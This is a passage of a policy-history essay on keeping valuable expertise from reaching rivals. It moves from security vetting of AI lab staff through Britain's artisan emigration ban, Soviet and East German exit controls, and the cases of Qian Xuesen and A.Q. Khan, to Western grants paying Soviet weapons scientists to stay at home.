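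More recent proposals would match vetting to a person's access. In the scheme Just Security published in 2026, most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government watch lists. People who query unreleased models would face a closer review of their foreign ties. The few who could copy the weights or disable a model's safeguards would need something like a clearance investigation, followed by continuous vetting. The SL5 Task Force, named after RAND's highest security level, has proposed a standard with similar grades.

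Labs have a practical reason to want the government's help with vetting candidates. When a Californian employer hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate, state law requires the employer to disclose the scope of the inquiry and let the candidate request the report. Tom Lyons, who works on countering economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a suspected spy could read what the company had found. Government investigators could withhold such material and give the lab only a recommendation.

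### What the government does now

Some lab employees already hold ordinary clearances. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Personnel Security Specialist* describes a team that ensures employees have the clearances needed to support classified government programmes. Those clearances protect the government's secrets and do not make OpenAI's training methods classified.

In June 2026 President Trump took a step towards wider vetting. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to develop security partnerships with "willing" AI companies, which may include help with personnel vetting. Companies do not have to take part. The deadline passed in early October, but there is no clear public evidence that any agency has begun vetting lab staff in general. An engineer who was vetted this way but never saw classified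 information or held a sensitive post would probably not have to report her holidays abroad.

An executive order from the same month sets up classified tests of frontier models, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). Lab staff who take part will presumably need clearances. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) relays a report that the models would stay in high-security environments during a 30-day review, with detailed access logs and limits on which employees could use them. These controls would protect the model during the review, but many employees would already know how the company had trained it.

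### Delay, citizenship and shared ideas

ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, put the wait for a defence contractor's first clearance in 2026 at 243 days for Top Secret and 197 for Secret. Of the 243 days, the investigation took 97 and adjudication took 126. Earlier waits were probably longer than agencies reported, since GAO found that much of their data for 2020 to 2024 understated the time.

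An engineer who waits eight months for a clearance may miss the training of an entire model, but interim decisions would reduce this problem. About 80 per cent of workers undergoing federal vetting start before the final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The estimate uses incomplete data and includes jobs that need no clearance, but it suggests that delay alone is a poor reason to reject clearances.

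Citizenship is a much bigger obstacle. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) says that only US citizens can obtain many of the clearances that government work on an AI crisis would require. The permanent resident in San Francisco who could work on controlled chip designs from her first day would normally be ineligible for them. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. A clearance rule would exclude fewer people than that, because the estimate includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad, but it would still exclude many.

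In June 2026, the Commerce Department briefly imposed controls on two of Anthropic's models. The company could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide and stopped its own foreign employees from using the models. Officials had earlier suggested barring foreign staff at all American labs from frontier models, but companies objected and the June executive order did not include the idea.

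A clearance system also needs classified information to protect. Under the executive order on classification, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. They cannot classify basic research that has no clear connection to national security. A training method a company developed with its own money does not normally qualify, so officials would need a contract, a government takeover or a new law to classify it.

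Even with that authority, officials would have to deal with everyone who already knew the method. If they classified a way of stabilising large training runs, engineers who had moved between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would know versions of it, and some would be foreign citizens. A company in Beijing might have published something very similar. Cleared Americans could then get into trouble for discussing a technique that students in China were free to read about. Officials could avoid some of this by classifying only new discoveries, but they would have to recognise an important one before it spread.

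### Cleared people who gave secrets away

Vetting sometimes clears people who go on to leak secrets. British officials cleared the physicist Klaus Fuchs for nuclear work, and while at Los Alamos he gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, held a Top Secret clearance when he posted classified documents in an online chat group. His superiors had warned him about looking at material he did not need, but he kept his access. A judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison in 2024.

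Noshir Gowadia is the closest parallel to an AI engineer. He worked on the propulsion system of the American B-2 stealth bomber and left that job in the 1980s. Between 2003 and 2005 he travelled to China to help design an exhaust nozzle that would make a cruise missile harder to detect. Prosecutors could still use his secrecy duties against him, and in 2011 a court sentenced him to 32 years in prison, but those duties had not stopped him from making the trips.

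These cases are weak evidence against vetting in general. Several million Americans hold clearances, and very few betray secrets to a foreign state. Nobody can count the people who were turned away by investigators or deterred by the prospect of prison. Vetting employees would also leave other gaps. According to attacksurfaceai's security newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap*, unauthorised users reportedly reached a restricted Anthropic model in April 2026 through a contractor's access.

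### Protecting a few methods

A lab could avoid many of these problems by letting only a few people know its most valuable methods. OpenAI has moved in this direction with what it calls "information tenting". Futurism, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company now lets fewer employees see sensitive information such as new algorithms, and limits where they may discuss it. OpenAI also keeps its computers off the internet unless someone approves a connection. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes labs recruiting people who know how to run such systems.

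A company can set up compartments without classifying anything, and it can admit a Chinese citizen it trusts. Suppose 40 people at a lab of 3,000 know the full recipe for its next model. The lab could afford to vet those 40 thoroughly, and most other employees who left for a foreign competitor would take only part of the recipe. The 40 would be as free to leave as anyone else, but the lab could offer them long notice periods on full pay, which would be too expensive for the whole staff.

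Compartments can slow research down. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted scientists to know only what their own jobs required. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, insisted on open discussion inside the laboratory because he thought physicists would solve problems faster that way. That openness also helped Fuchs learn the information he passed on.

An AI engineer working out why a training run failed may likewise need to know what another team did to the data. Compartments therefore probably suit an unusual training method better than everyday debugging. They are also hard to keep small, because once a method works, the lab will want to use it in every model, and the engineers training those models will have to learn it. RAND has warned more generally that overly strict security requirements could limit innovation and create barriers for small firms.

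## Britain's ban on emigrating artisans, 1718 to 1824

Governments have long tried to keep valuable skills at home. From the late thirteenth century Venice concentrated its glassmakers on the island of Murano, at first largely for fear of fire, and it forbade them to practise their craft abroad. The popular story that the republic sent assassins after those who left rests on a text that many historians consider a forgery. The evidence that glassmakers left despite the ban is stronger. By the late sixteenth century Venetians were making glass in Antwerp and London. In 1665 the French minister Colbert hired mirror makers from Murano for a new factory in Paris. Venice's ambassador pressed them to return with threats and offers of pardon, and most had gone home by 1667. The French continued without them, and before the end of the century they were casting larger plates than Venice could make.

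Britain's attempt lasted just over a century and left much fuller records.

### The laws

John Law, a Scottish financier working for the French government, hired a group of 200 to 300 people, including wives and apprentices, to work in France, according to Bensimon's *Artisans Abroad* (2023). Parliament responded with *An act to prevent the inconveniencies arising from seducing artificers* (skilled manual workers), which began the British ban. Historians date the act to 1718 or 1719 because the parliamentary session ran across both years.

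In April 1814 the government printed a summary of the penalties in The Gazette, its official newspaper. Anyone who persuaded a metalworker, clockmaker or other artisan to go abroad faced a fine of up to £100 and three months in prison. A British ambassador or consul could warn an artisan already abroad to come home. If he had not returned within six months, he lost his property in Britain, could no longer inherit, and legally became an alien.

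The authorities could also act before an artisan left. If one witness swore that a clockmaker was preparing to emigrate, a magistrate could demand security that he would appear in court, and jail him if he refused. A court that convicted him could keep him in prison until he gave security not to leave the country.

In 1749 Parliament extended the ban on recruiting artisans to every manufacture in Great Britain and Ireland. The fine rose to £500 for each worker recruited, with a year in prison. A second offence carried a fine of £1,000 per worker and two years in prison. The same Act banned the export of tools for making woollen and silk cloth. A customs officer who knowingly let them through was fined £100 and lost his post. Half of the forfeited money went to whoever brought the case.

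Later Acts covered machines for the cotton, iron and steel industries, and models and plans of those machines, as the full notice in Luddite Bicentenary's *12th April 1814* (2014) shows. In *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (1973), the historian David Jeremy counted ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 against the emigration of artisans and the export of machinery.

### Oaths, consuls and smugglers

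The first Act had some early success. Warnings from British diplomats brought home artisans whom Law had recruited, although his financial schemes collapsed in 1720 and the jobs must have looked less secure by then.

Stopping people at the ports was harder. Most emigration was legal, and Bensimon notes that 100,000 people left Ulster alone for the United States between 1783 and 1812. A skilled weaver could call himself a labourer, and a customs officer had little evidence beyond his oath. Few false oaths left a trace, but *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) quotes one example. Samuel Mearbeck, who had taken his cutlery tools to America, wrote to his mother in 1817 that customs officers in Boston had asked how he got out of England without swearing falsely. The officers laughed and wrote down his answer, a line from the satirist Samuel Butler: "He that imposes an oath makes it, not he who for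 convenience takes it."

Jeremy's *Damming the Flood* is the main study of how the Board of Trade, the government's commerce department, ran the policy from 1780 to 1843. Jeremy concluded that the policy grew more contradictory and less enforceable, despite the ingenuity of the officials in charge. Bensimon, drawing on that work, reports that the Board made limited efforts until about 1807 and then gave up trying to block artisans and machines. When unemployed arms workers in Birmingham wanted to take their tools to America in 1812, the Board of Trade made no threats and suggested that the Board of Ordnance, which supplied the army, find them work.

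It is unclear how often the courts punished anyone. Jeremy cites a few entries on prosecutions in the Privy Council and Board of Trade papers, but these can't be used to estimate a conviction rate, and Bensimon says that nobody has systematically studied how the Acts were enforced. Recruiters seem to have had more to fear than emigrants. In 1798–9 a court tried Lieven Bauwens, a businessman and engineer, and his British associates for luring workers to France by telling them they were going to Hamburg. The historian J. R. Harris found several French agents who feared arrest, and cases in which the authorities seized agents' relatives or the workers they had hired. He therefore rejected the idea that the laws went unenforced.

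Consuls were supposed to find artisans who had already emigrated. According to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog summary of Jeremy's article, consuls could seldom identify offenders, except for one energetic consul in Philadelphia. Even when a warning reached an artisan, it might achieve little, since the threatened loss of land and inheritance would not deter a journeyman who expected neither.

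Machines were smuggled out too. In 1822 a Board of Trade informer described how smugglers hid machinery in packages, sent them to Rye and other small ports, and had fishermen take them across the Channel. The blog summary adds that exporters could buy insurance against discovery. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the radical MP Joseph Hume told the Commons in 1825 that customs officers also struggled to tell prohibited machines from permitted ones.

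### Samuel Slater

The most famous person to evade the ban was Samuel Slater. In 1783 he began an apprenticeship in Derbyshire under Jedediah Strutt, a former partner of Richard Arkwright, whose water frame spun cotton yarn by water power, and three years later he was an overseer. According to Jeremy's 1973 article, he decided to leave after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had rewarded an immigrant machine builder. According to City Journal, he told nobody, pretended to be a farmer, sailed on 1 September 1789 and landed in New York 66 days later. Because the law also banned the export of plans, he relied on memory.

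Slater quickly left his first job, in a New York factory with poor machines and no water power. According to the New England Historical Society, the Rhode Island merchant Moses Brown and his partners already had machines based on Arkwright's design but couldn't get them to work. Some version of the design had therefore reached America before Slater did, but Brown lacked someone who had spent years keeping such machines running.

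Slater knew how the machines fitted together, the order in which cotton passed through them and how to manage a mill, but he could not make the parts alone. Local carpenters and blacksmiths built the frames, and Pliny Earle of Massachusetts made the wire teeth for the carding machines, which comb the cotton before spinning. In the traditional account, the first carding machine failed because the teeth sat at the wrong angle, and the two men had to find the fault. *The Making of a Hero*, a study of this episode, disputes that Slater worked strictly from memory and without significant help. The mill started up in December 1790. Its first workers were ten children and an adult supervisor, according to *The Industrial Revolution in the United States* (Rosenbloom 2025), so one experienced man was enough to set unskilled people to work.

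Some machines could be copied without a skilled emigrant like Samuel Slater. The spinning jenny was a simpler, hand-powered device, and within five years of its patent two were running in Philadelphia, one built by a local craftsman. The spinning mule, which combined features of the jenny and the water frame, was harder to copy. Jeremy records that a mule reached Philadelphia in 1783, but the man who tried to assemble it failed.

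### Workers on the Continent

The French government had been paying for people as well as machines since the middle of the eighteenth century. John Holker, a Lancashire Catholic who had fought for the Jacobites, settled in Rouen in 1751 to bring its cotton industry up to English standards. According to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*, he spent several decades collecting samples and tools for French officials and enticing English workmen to France. Harris traced about 1,000 British artisans and manufacturers who moved to France between 1710 and 1800. That is only about eleven a year, though the figure leaves out anyone who escaped notice at the time.

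Bensimon estimates that British iron technology was some 35 years ahead of French in 1817. That year, the French ironmaster Georges Dufaud toured the Crawshay family's works in South Wales as their guest and saw the stages of production. George Crawshay later visited the works that Dufaud managed in France and told him, "You stole it from us."

But Dufaud could not copy everything he had seen. From 1820 he brought over some fifty British workers, although the ban still covered ironworkers. Most were puddlers, who stirred molten iron to remove the carbon and judged from its look and feel when it was ready. He later told an official inquiry that his French workers burned more fuel and wasted more iron, and that men hired in their early twenties did not become as skilled as those who had grown up with the work. The inquiry was about duties on British iron, so he had a reason to stress his costs.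 But his son complained about the same expense in private letters, and the family would hardly have paid it if drawings had been enough.

Collins later found this kind of tacit knowledge among laser builders. Jeremy similarly concluded, in a later paper in *The Invention and Diffusion of New Technology in the Global Cotton Industry*, that the spread of new cotton methods between Britain, France and the United States depended heavily on migrant artisans.

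### Repeal in two stages

By the 1820s the ban had few defenders in Parliament. In February 1824 Hume asked for a committee to examine it, along with the laws against trade unions and the ban on exporting machinery. In the debate, recorded in Hansard's *Commons Chamber*, Hume argued that a rich man could move to France and spend his fortune there, while a poor man whose only wealth was his skill could not take it where it would earn most. If some artisans left, those who stayed would face less competition for work.

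William Huskisson, president of the Board of Trade, largely agreed about the artisans. He thought that those who wanted to keep such a law had to prove it necessary, and that this one had produced nothing but perjury. He also said the law had unintentionally kept workers abroad. Many British workers in France would have come home when trade there was bad, but they believed the law had made them outlaws.

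The committee reported in May that stopping a determined artisan from leaving was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" under the existing laws or any new one, according to Hansard. It also found that many emigrants had stayed abroad because they wrongly thought they had incurred penalties. Parliament repealed the ban on artisans in June 1824.

The ban on machinery survived because textile manufacturers fought for it. Hume said it would be wiser to export the machines and keep the workmen. The Manchester machine makers answered that building a spinning machine now took several specialised trades, including separate makers of spindles, rollers and bobbins, so one emigrant could no longer carry the whole craft abroad. A finished machine, however, gave a foreign workshop everything it needed to make copies.

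Witnesses disagreed about what foreigners needed in order to copy a machine. London engineers led by Henry Maudslay told Parliament that the French could work from drawings in an encyclopaedia. Manufacturers from Manchester and Glasgow replied that a copyist needed a full-size machine, and that even a model was not enough. Each side's view suited its business, since the engineers hoped to sell machines abroad and the manufacturers wanted to keep them from foreign competitors. But Jeremy suggests that the two sides were also describing different workshops. Maudslay had developed precision tools for cutting metal, and probably assumed too readily that foreigners could match the work he did with them.

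From 1825 the Board of Trade decided machine by machine what exporters could send abroad. It received 2,098 licence applications by 1843 and refused about 10 per cent. It was stricter about exports to Europe and the United States than to places like Egypt that posed no competitive threat. Smuggling continued, and Parliament lifted the remaining controls in August 1843.

### Failure or delay

Rosenbloom calls the laws largely ineffective and observes that most new British technologies were in use overseas within a decade. The supporting dates come from unpublished notes by the economic historian Gregory Clark. James Watt's steam engine reached the Continent in three years and the spinning jenny in four, but the water frame took ten and the spinning mule twenty.

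The longer delays for some textile machines are only weak evidence that the ban worked. Watt's firm was able to export steam engines regularly, even during the French wars, but the jenny, also a textile machine, crossed almost as fast as the steam engine. The slower machines were more complicated, so one would expect them to take longer with or without a ban.

Judging the laws by first use also makes it easy to conclude that they failed, because a single working machine is not an industry. In 1800 the United States had about 2,000 cotton spindles operating and Britain had 3.3 million. That gap might otherwise suggest that the ban worked, but Rosenbloom attributes most of it to cheaper labour and capital in Britain and the advantages of large-scale production. American mills multiplied after December 1807, when Congress banned trade with Britain, shutting out British cloth. Americans also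 knew about the new British ironmaking methods but still used the old ones into the 1830s because they lacked cheap coal of the right kind.

Historians can't isolate the effect of the laws because there is no similar industry whose workers were free to leave. From 1749 the ban on recruiting covered every British manufacture and every foreign country. There were also other barriers to the spread of know-how. Mill owners built high walls and turned strangers away, artisans were reluctant to teach foreigners who might undercut their wages, and Britain was at war with France for most of 1793 to 1815. In a later paper, Jeremy calls secretiveness the greatest barrier to the spread of cotton technology.

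The closest available comparison is with the period after repeal. Thousands of British workers moved to the Continent between the 1820s and the 1840s, far more than Harris found for the whole eighteenth century. Some may have left because they no longer feared the law, but emigration had begun to grow with the peace of 1815, nine years before repeal, and many of the later migrants were railway labourers, whom the ban was never meant to stop.

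The laws probably made recruiting more expensive and slowed some transfers by months or a few years, but nobody can say how large the overall effect was. The delay was short in one case where the dates are known. In 1787 British customs officers foiled a scheme by the American Tench Coxe to smuggle out plans of Arkwright's water frame, but within a year he had obtained models of the machines by other means.

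## Scientists kept at home in the twentieth century

Britain's artisans could evade the ban easily because most other people were free to leave. The Soviet Union and East Germany avoided this problem by requiring everyone to ask for permission to leave. The United States imposed narrower restrictions in the 1950s, when it stopped some Chinese scientists and students from leaving. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments tried paying its weapons scientists to stay at home.

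### The Soviet exit visa

A Soviet citizen needed an exit visa to go abroad for any purpose. Jews hoping to move to Israel made up a large share of those who applied to emigrate in the 1970s, and their cases are the best documented. An applicant needed an invitation from a relative abroad and usually a reference from her employer, so her manager knew her plans before the visa office made a decision. Many applicants lost their jobs at this point, and someone without a job risked prosecution for "parasitism".

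Soviet officials often refused to let scientists and engineers leave the country because of their past access to state secrets. They rarely put a refusal in writing or said which secrets were at issue. A 1991 law limited secrecy refusals to five years, though the period could be extended. Russia kept a version of that rule, which later came before the European Court of Human Rights.

Before 1991 the wait could be much longer. Vladimir Slepak, a radio engineer who had worked on air-defence systems, applied to leave in 1970 and got permission in 1987. What he knew about Soviet radar in 1970 must have been of little use to anyone by then. Alexander Lerner, a leading specialist in control systems, applied in 1971 and left in 1988.

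Protecting secrets was probably only part of the purpose. The Wende Museum's *The Education Tax and the Jackson-Vanik Amendment*, a chapter from a history of the emigration movement, describes how the numbers of exit visas and of "refuseniks", people whom officials had refused, rose together. Their hardship was a warning to anyone else thinking of applying. An engineer who had watched a colleague lose his job and wait ten years might well decide not to apply.

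The Soviet state kept these scientists but made little use of them. Lerner lost his research post after he applied to emigrate, so Soviet industry mostly went without the skills that the state had kept from other countries. Refuseniks held seminars in Moscow flats to keep up with their fields.

Exit visas could not prevent every defection, because the Soviet Union had to send some specialists abroad on business. It usually kept their families at home to discourage them from defecting, as Chinese officials may now be doing with the relatives of AI executives. This did not always work. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a biological weapons institute in Leningrad, defected during a work trip to Paris and told British intelligence about a secret programme far larger than it had suspected.

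### The tax on educated emigrants

In August 1972 the Soviet government began charging emigrants for their higher education, saying it wanted to recover what the state had spent on their studies. According to WordDisk's *Diploma tax*, a graduate of Moscow State University had to pay 12,200 roubles, about seven years' pay at the then average salary of 130 to 150 roubles a month. Shindler (1972), in *The Price of a Jew*, cited an estimate that the tax would affect at least 30 per cent of the emigrants then waiting for exit permits.

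Few Soviet families could pay a tax this high without help from abroad, so for most people it worked as a ban, even though a tax is in principle milder because it compensates the state and lets the person leave.

Twenty-one American Nobel laureates soon condemned the tax, and Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed withholding normal tariff terms from the Soviet Union unless it eased its emigration policy. In early 1973 Soviet officials told five Jews they could leave without paying, but the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Congressmen React Cooly to Report of Soviet Waivers* reported that a few exemptions would not persuade Congress to drop the proposal. Officials stopped collecting the tax that spring. Congress passed the Jackson–Vanik amendment anyway, and it became law in January 1975. It denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration or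 charged more than a nominal fee for it.

The pressure ended the tax within months but did not win a general right to leave. The Soviet government rejected the trade agreement on these terms. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975, rose above 50,000 in 1979 and dropped below 1,000 in 1986. The amendment stayed the same from 1975 onwards, so it cannot explain those swings, which more closely follow relations between Moscow and Washington. The Carnegie Council's *Jackson-Vanik* (2010) criticised the amendment for still applying to Russia nearly two decades after the Soviet Union ended, and Congress lifted it only in 2012.

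### East Germany before and after the Wall

East Germany had a more urgent problem than the Soviet Union because its citizens could move to a richer country that shared their language and treated them as citizens on arrival. Between 1949 and August 1961, about 2.7 million people left, from a population of some 18 million. Many were young and well trained. West German counts from the mid-1950s onwards include roughly 15,000 engineers and technicians and several thousand doctors.

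The East German government tried partial measures first. It closed the land border with West Germany in 1952, and in 1957 it made leaving without permission a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. But an engineer from Dresden could still travel to East Berlin, take a local train to West Berlin and fly out from there. Police checked the trains, but a passenger with no luggage looked like any other visitor.

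On 13 August 1961 the East German government closed the border inside Berlin and began to build the Wall. About 200,000 people had left the country in 1960. In 1962 about 21,000 left, fewer than 6,000 of them by escaping across the border; others had official permission. Total closure can keep people in, and its effect here is much easier to isolate than that of Britain's artisan laws, because the date of the change is exact, the fall was about 90 per cent, and nothing else that happened that August could plausibly explain it.

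To keep its scientists and engineers at home, East Germany had to stop almost everybody from leaving, because border guards could not tell who had technical training. It posted tens of thousands of border troops and authorised them to shoot, and at least 140 people died at the Berlin Wall alone. The secret police vetted scientists before letting them attend conferences in the West. Other Eastern Bloc governments also had to guard their own borders with the West and hand back any East Germans they caught. When Hungary stopped doing this in September 1989, tens of thousands of East Germans left through Austria within weeks, and the Wall opened in November.

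How much the economy gained is less certain. It did steady in the 1960s, but the government also began economic reforms in 1963. The engineers kept at home still fell behind the frontier. In 1988 East Germany proudly presented a prototype of a one-megabit memory chip, about two years after Japanese companies had started selling theirs in quantity. Isolation was only one cause of that gap, since Western bans on exports of chipmaking equipment also contributed.

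### Qian Xuesen

The American government wanted to keep Qian Xuesen's knowledge out of China. Qian, who was born in Hangzhou, came to the United States on a scholarship in 1935 and became one of its best rocket scientists. He earned his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and worked on classified projects during the Second World War. In 1945 the Air Force sent him to Germany to question Wernher von Braun and other rocket engineers. He applied for American citizenship in 1949.

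In June 1950 the government withdrew Qian's security clearance on the grounds that he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied. He decided to go back to China. In August, shortly before his flight, immigration officials served him with an order not to leave, and customs officers seized about 800 kilograms of books and papers he was shipping home. Officials detained him for about two weeks in September.

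The US government kept Qian Xuesen in the country under a wartime power to stop foreigners from leaving when their departure would harm American interests. Similar rules are still in force. The government also ordered his deportation as a former Communist in 1951, so for four years he was both under a deportation order and forbidden to leave. Qian continued to teach at Caltech without access to secret work, had to stay in the Los Angeles area, and wrote a textbook on control theory. The government also held back more than a hundred other Chinese people with scientific or technical training.

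Qian Xuesen left the United States in September 1955, after American and Chinese diplomats had begun talks in Geneva about each other's detained citizens and China had freed eleven American airmen. A year later he became the first head of the academy that ran China's missile programme. China fired a copy of a Soviet missile in 1960, successfully flew its own design in 1964 and launched a missile with a live nuclear warhead in 1966.

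American officials could argue that the delay had worked. By 1955 Qian had been away from classified work for five years, and most American work on intercontinental missiles came after 1950. China's first missiles followed Soviet designs, and specific American secrets are hard to find in them. The Soviet Union sent China engineers and sample missiles until 1960.

But the secrets Qian knew were probably less valuable than his experience of running a large rocket project, which very few people in China had. He could plan one, choose and teach its staff, and explain to ministers why they should pay for it, and those skills did not go out of date during his five years at Caltech. Keeping him there may not even have delayed China much. In 1950 the country was entering the Korean War and had little industry, and it did not start a missile programme until 1956, a few months after he arrived.

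The other common reading is that the government created the problem it feared. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official who had insisted in 1950 that Qian must not leave, later called his treatment "the stupidest thing this country ever did". The order of events partly supports this reading. Qian had a professorship and a pending application for citizenship, and he announced his departure only after losing his clearance. But he also had family in China, had visited in 1947 and had considered posts there, so he might have gone home anyway.

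Nobody can know what Qian Xuesen would have done had the policy been different, but the exit order seems to have been its weakest part. It delayed his departure by only five years, after which he led Chinese rocketry for much longer, and it gave him a strong reason not to return to the United States. The withdrawal of his clearance probably mattered more, because it took away the work that had kept him in California.

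### Abdul Qadeer Khan

Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who later led his country's uranium enrichment, faced no exit order. In 1972 he joined an Amsterdam engineering company that worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German company. Urenco made centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to separate out the kind of uranium used in reactors and bombs. In late 1974 Khan spent 16 days at Urenco's plant in Almelo, translating the designs of an advanced German centrifuge into Dutch. He had already written to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help.

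Khan's colleague Frits Veerman noticed centrifuge drawings at Khan's house and reported them. Dutch officials had Khan moved to less sensitive work in October 1975 but did not arrest him. Ruud Lubbers, then economics minister and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch to let Khan continue so that it could watch him. In December 1975 Khan took his family to Pakistan on holiday and resigned from there. A Dutch court convicted him in absentia of attempted espionage in 1983, but an appeals court overturned the verdict on procedural grounds.

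Khan took designs, the names of the companies that made the parts, and three years' experience of how the parts fitted together. The list of suppliers was as useful as the drawings, because Pakistan could not make many of the components and bought them from European firms. Even so, Pakistan did not enrich uranium to weapons grade until the first half of the 1980s. Khan later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

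An exit ban on Abdul Qadeer Khan would have helped only if Dutch officials had been willing to use it on a man they only suspected. Even then, he could have passed the centrifuge drawings to someone else. The earlier mistake was letting him read them, since he lacked clearance for some of what he saw at Almelo. Compartmentalizing information, as some AI labs now do, would have done more good than an exit ban.

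### Missile engineers at a Moscow airport

When the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that thousands of its scientists might follow Khan's example. Their pay had fallen steeply, and some of them knew how to build nuclear or biological weapons.

Russia could still stop people from leaving, and did so at least once. Security officers at a Moscow airport prevented a group of missile specialists from boarding a flight to North Korea, probably in October 1992. The Independent's *Russia blocks scientists' departure*, a Reuters report from the time, quoted a Russian security official who said a first group of ten had already gone in August. IOL's *Russian documents show designs similar to North Korean missiles*, a much later Washington Post story, dates the incident to August 1993 and counts more than 60 specialists and relatives. The specialists came from the Makeyev bureau, which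 designed missiles for submarines, and North Korea had offered them $1,200 a month, which for some of them was 200 times what they earned at home.

American, Russian and South Korean intelligence officials later concluded that some Makeyev scientists had reached North Korea after all. But North Korea did not successfully test a missile resembling one of their designs until June 2016, more than twenty years later. Weapons experts told the Post that the country had lacked the materials, engineers and machine tools to build it. The evidence linking the scientists to the missile is partly circumstantial, and drawings may have reached Pyongyang without them. If the link is real, these shortages delayed North Korea far longer than the Russian officers did.

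### Paying weapons scientists to stay

The main Western response was the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia signed its founding agreement in 1992. The agreement took provisional effect on 2 March 1994, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*. The Arms Control Association's *Science in the Pursuit of Peace* describes the centre's aim as keeping weapons scientists at home and away from countries that might use them to build weapons. A similar centre opened in Ukraine.

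A weapons scientist applied through his institute with a civilian project, such as a cancer drug or a safer reactor. His government had to approve the proposal before the funding countries reviewed it. If they accepted it, the centre paid him directly into his bank account. According to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a senior scientist received $20 to $22 a day tax-free, when the average Russian worker earned about $4.

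GAO counted about 9,700 senior scientists on American-funded projects by the end of 2000, and about 21,000 on projects from all funders. Estimates of the number of such scientists in the whole former Soviet Union ranged from 30,000 to 75,000, so the American projects had employed between an eighth and a third of them. ISTC's *Fact Sheet* now lists a total of more than $1.6 billion in funding for over 4,500 projects.

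Most participants gave the projects only part of their time. The US National Research Council's *The ISTC After Two Years* (1996) concluded from talks with directors and researchers that the grants covered about half of a scientist's working time. GAO's later figures were lower. In 2000, three-quarters of the senior scientists worked 100 days or fewer on American-funded projects, and only 207 of 6,544 worked full time. The agreements did not let auditors ask what the scientists did on other days, nor did they prevent a Russian physicist from spending those days on Russian nuclear weapons.

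The committee thought part-time support was enough, because the ISTC had never aimed to end weapons work in Russia. A scientist who could feed his family had less reason to listen to a recruiter from Tehran, whatever he did with the rest of his week. This argument is sensible but difficult to test. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, testimony from later in 2001, noted that it was hard to judge the effect of American aid on scientists' motives.

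The feared exodus was also small before the centre had paid anyone. The National Research Council's *Emigration of Scientists and Engineers* (1996) cites Russian figures showing that slightly more than 2,000 people a year emigrated from the science sector between 1990 and 1993. Employment in research institutes across the former Soviet Union fell by 40 per cent between 1989 and 1993, but most of those who left the institutes took other work at home, which hurt Russian science without sending dangerous expertise abroad.

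Low totals are only partly reassuring, because a few experts may be enough for a weapons programme. Andrew Weber, a Pentagon adviser, estimated that about 300 scientists from Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, had emigrated. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, no one knew how many of them had gone to countries of concern. Igor Domaradskij, a former institute director, wrote in his memoirs that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in March 1992 because he was desperate for work.

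Know-how could also leave without scientists emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) reported that institutes in Russia and other former Soviet states were increasingly passing it on by training foreigners. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg. Neither a salary grant nor an exit ban would have prevented such training, though a rule like the American one on deemed exports might have.

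Programmes of this kind are also hard to end. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined a related American scheme that began in 1994. GAO had complete payment records for 97 projects, and more than half of the roughly 6,450 scientists in them had never claimed experience with weapons of mass destruction. At least 972 were too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. Officials at ten institutes said the money helped them recruit younger staff, which was close to the opposite of its purpose. Russia left the ISTC in 2015, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan.

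### What Russian scientists said they would do

The best evidence on whether the payments worked comes from a survey by Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at the Livermore weapons laboratory, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist, reported in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, a summary of a lecture that Ball gave in December 2004, reports that they questioned more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes, and that 21 per cent said they would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field.

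Half of the sample had received a Western grant. Of these, 12 per cent were willing to move, compared with 25 per cent of those who had never received one. Ball concluded that "the programs work". Scientists with a background in weapons research were neither more nor less willing than the rest. (The two groups average 18.5 per cent, not 21, so the lecture summary must leave out some detail of how Ball and Gerber counted.)

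The gap of 13 percentage points is large, but the survey cannot show that grants caused it. Ball and Gerber asked each scientist only once and did not assign grants at random. Scientists who win Western grants may already have friends in the West and little interest in moving to North Korea. Grant holders also have an obvious reason to give the answer funders want, and the American State Department paid for the survey through its science-centre programme. Comparing them with scientists who had applied and failed would help a little, but only 12 per cent of the sample were in that group. Scientists who say they would consider a move may also never make one.

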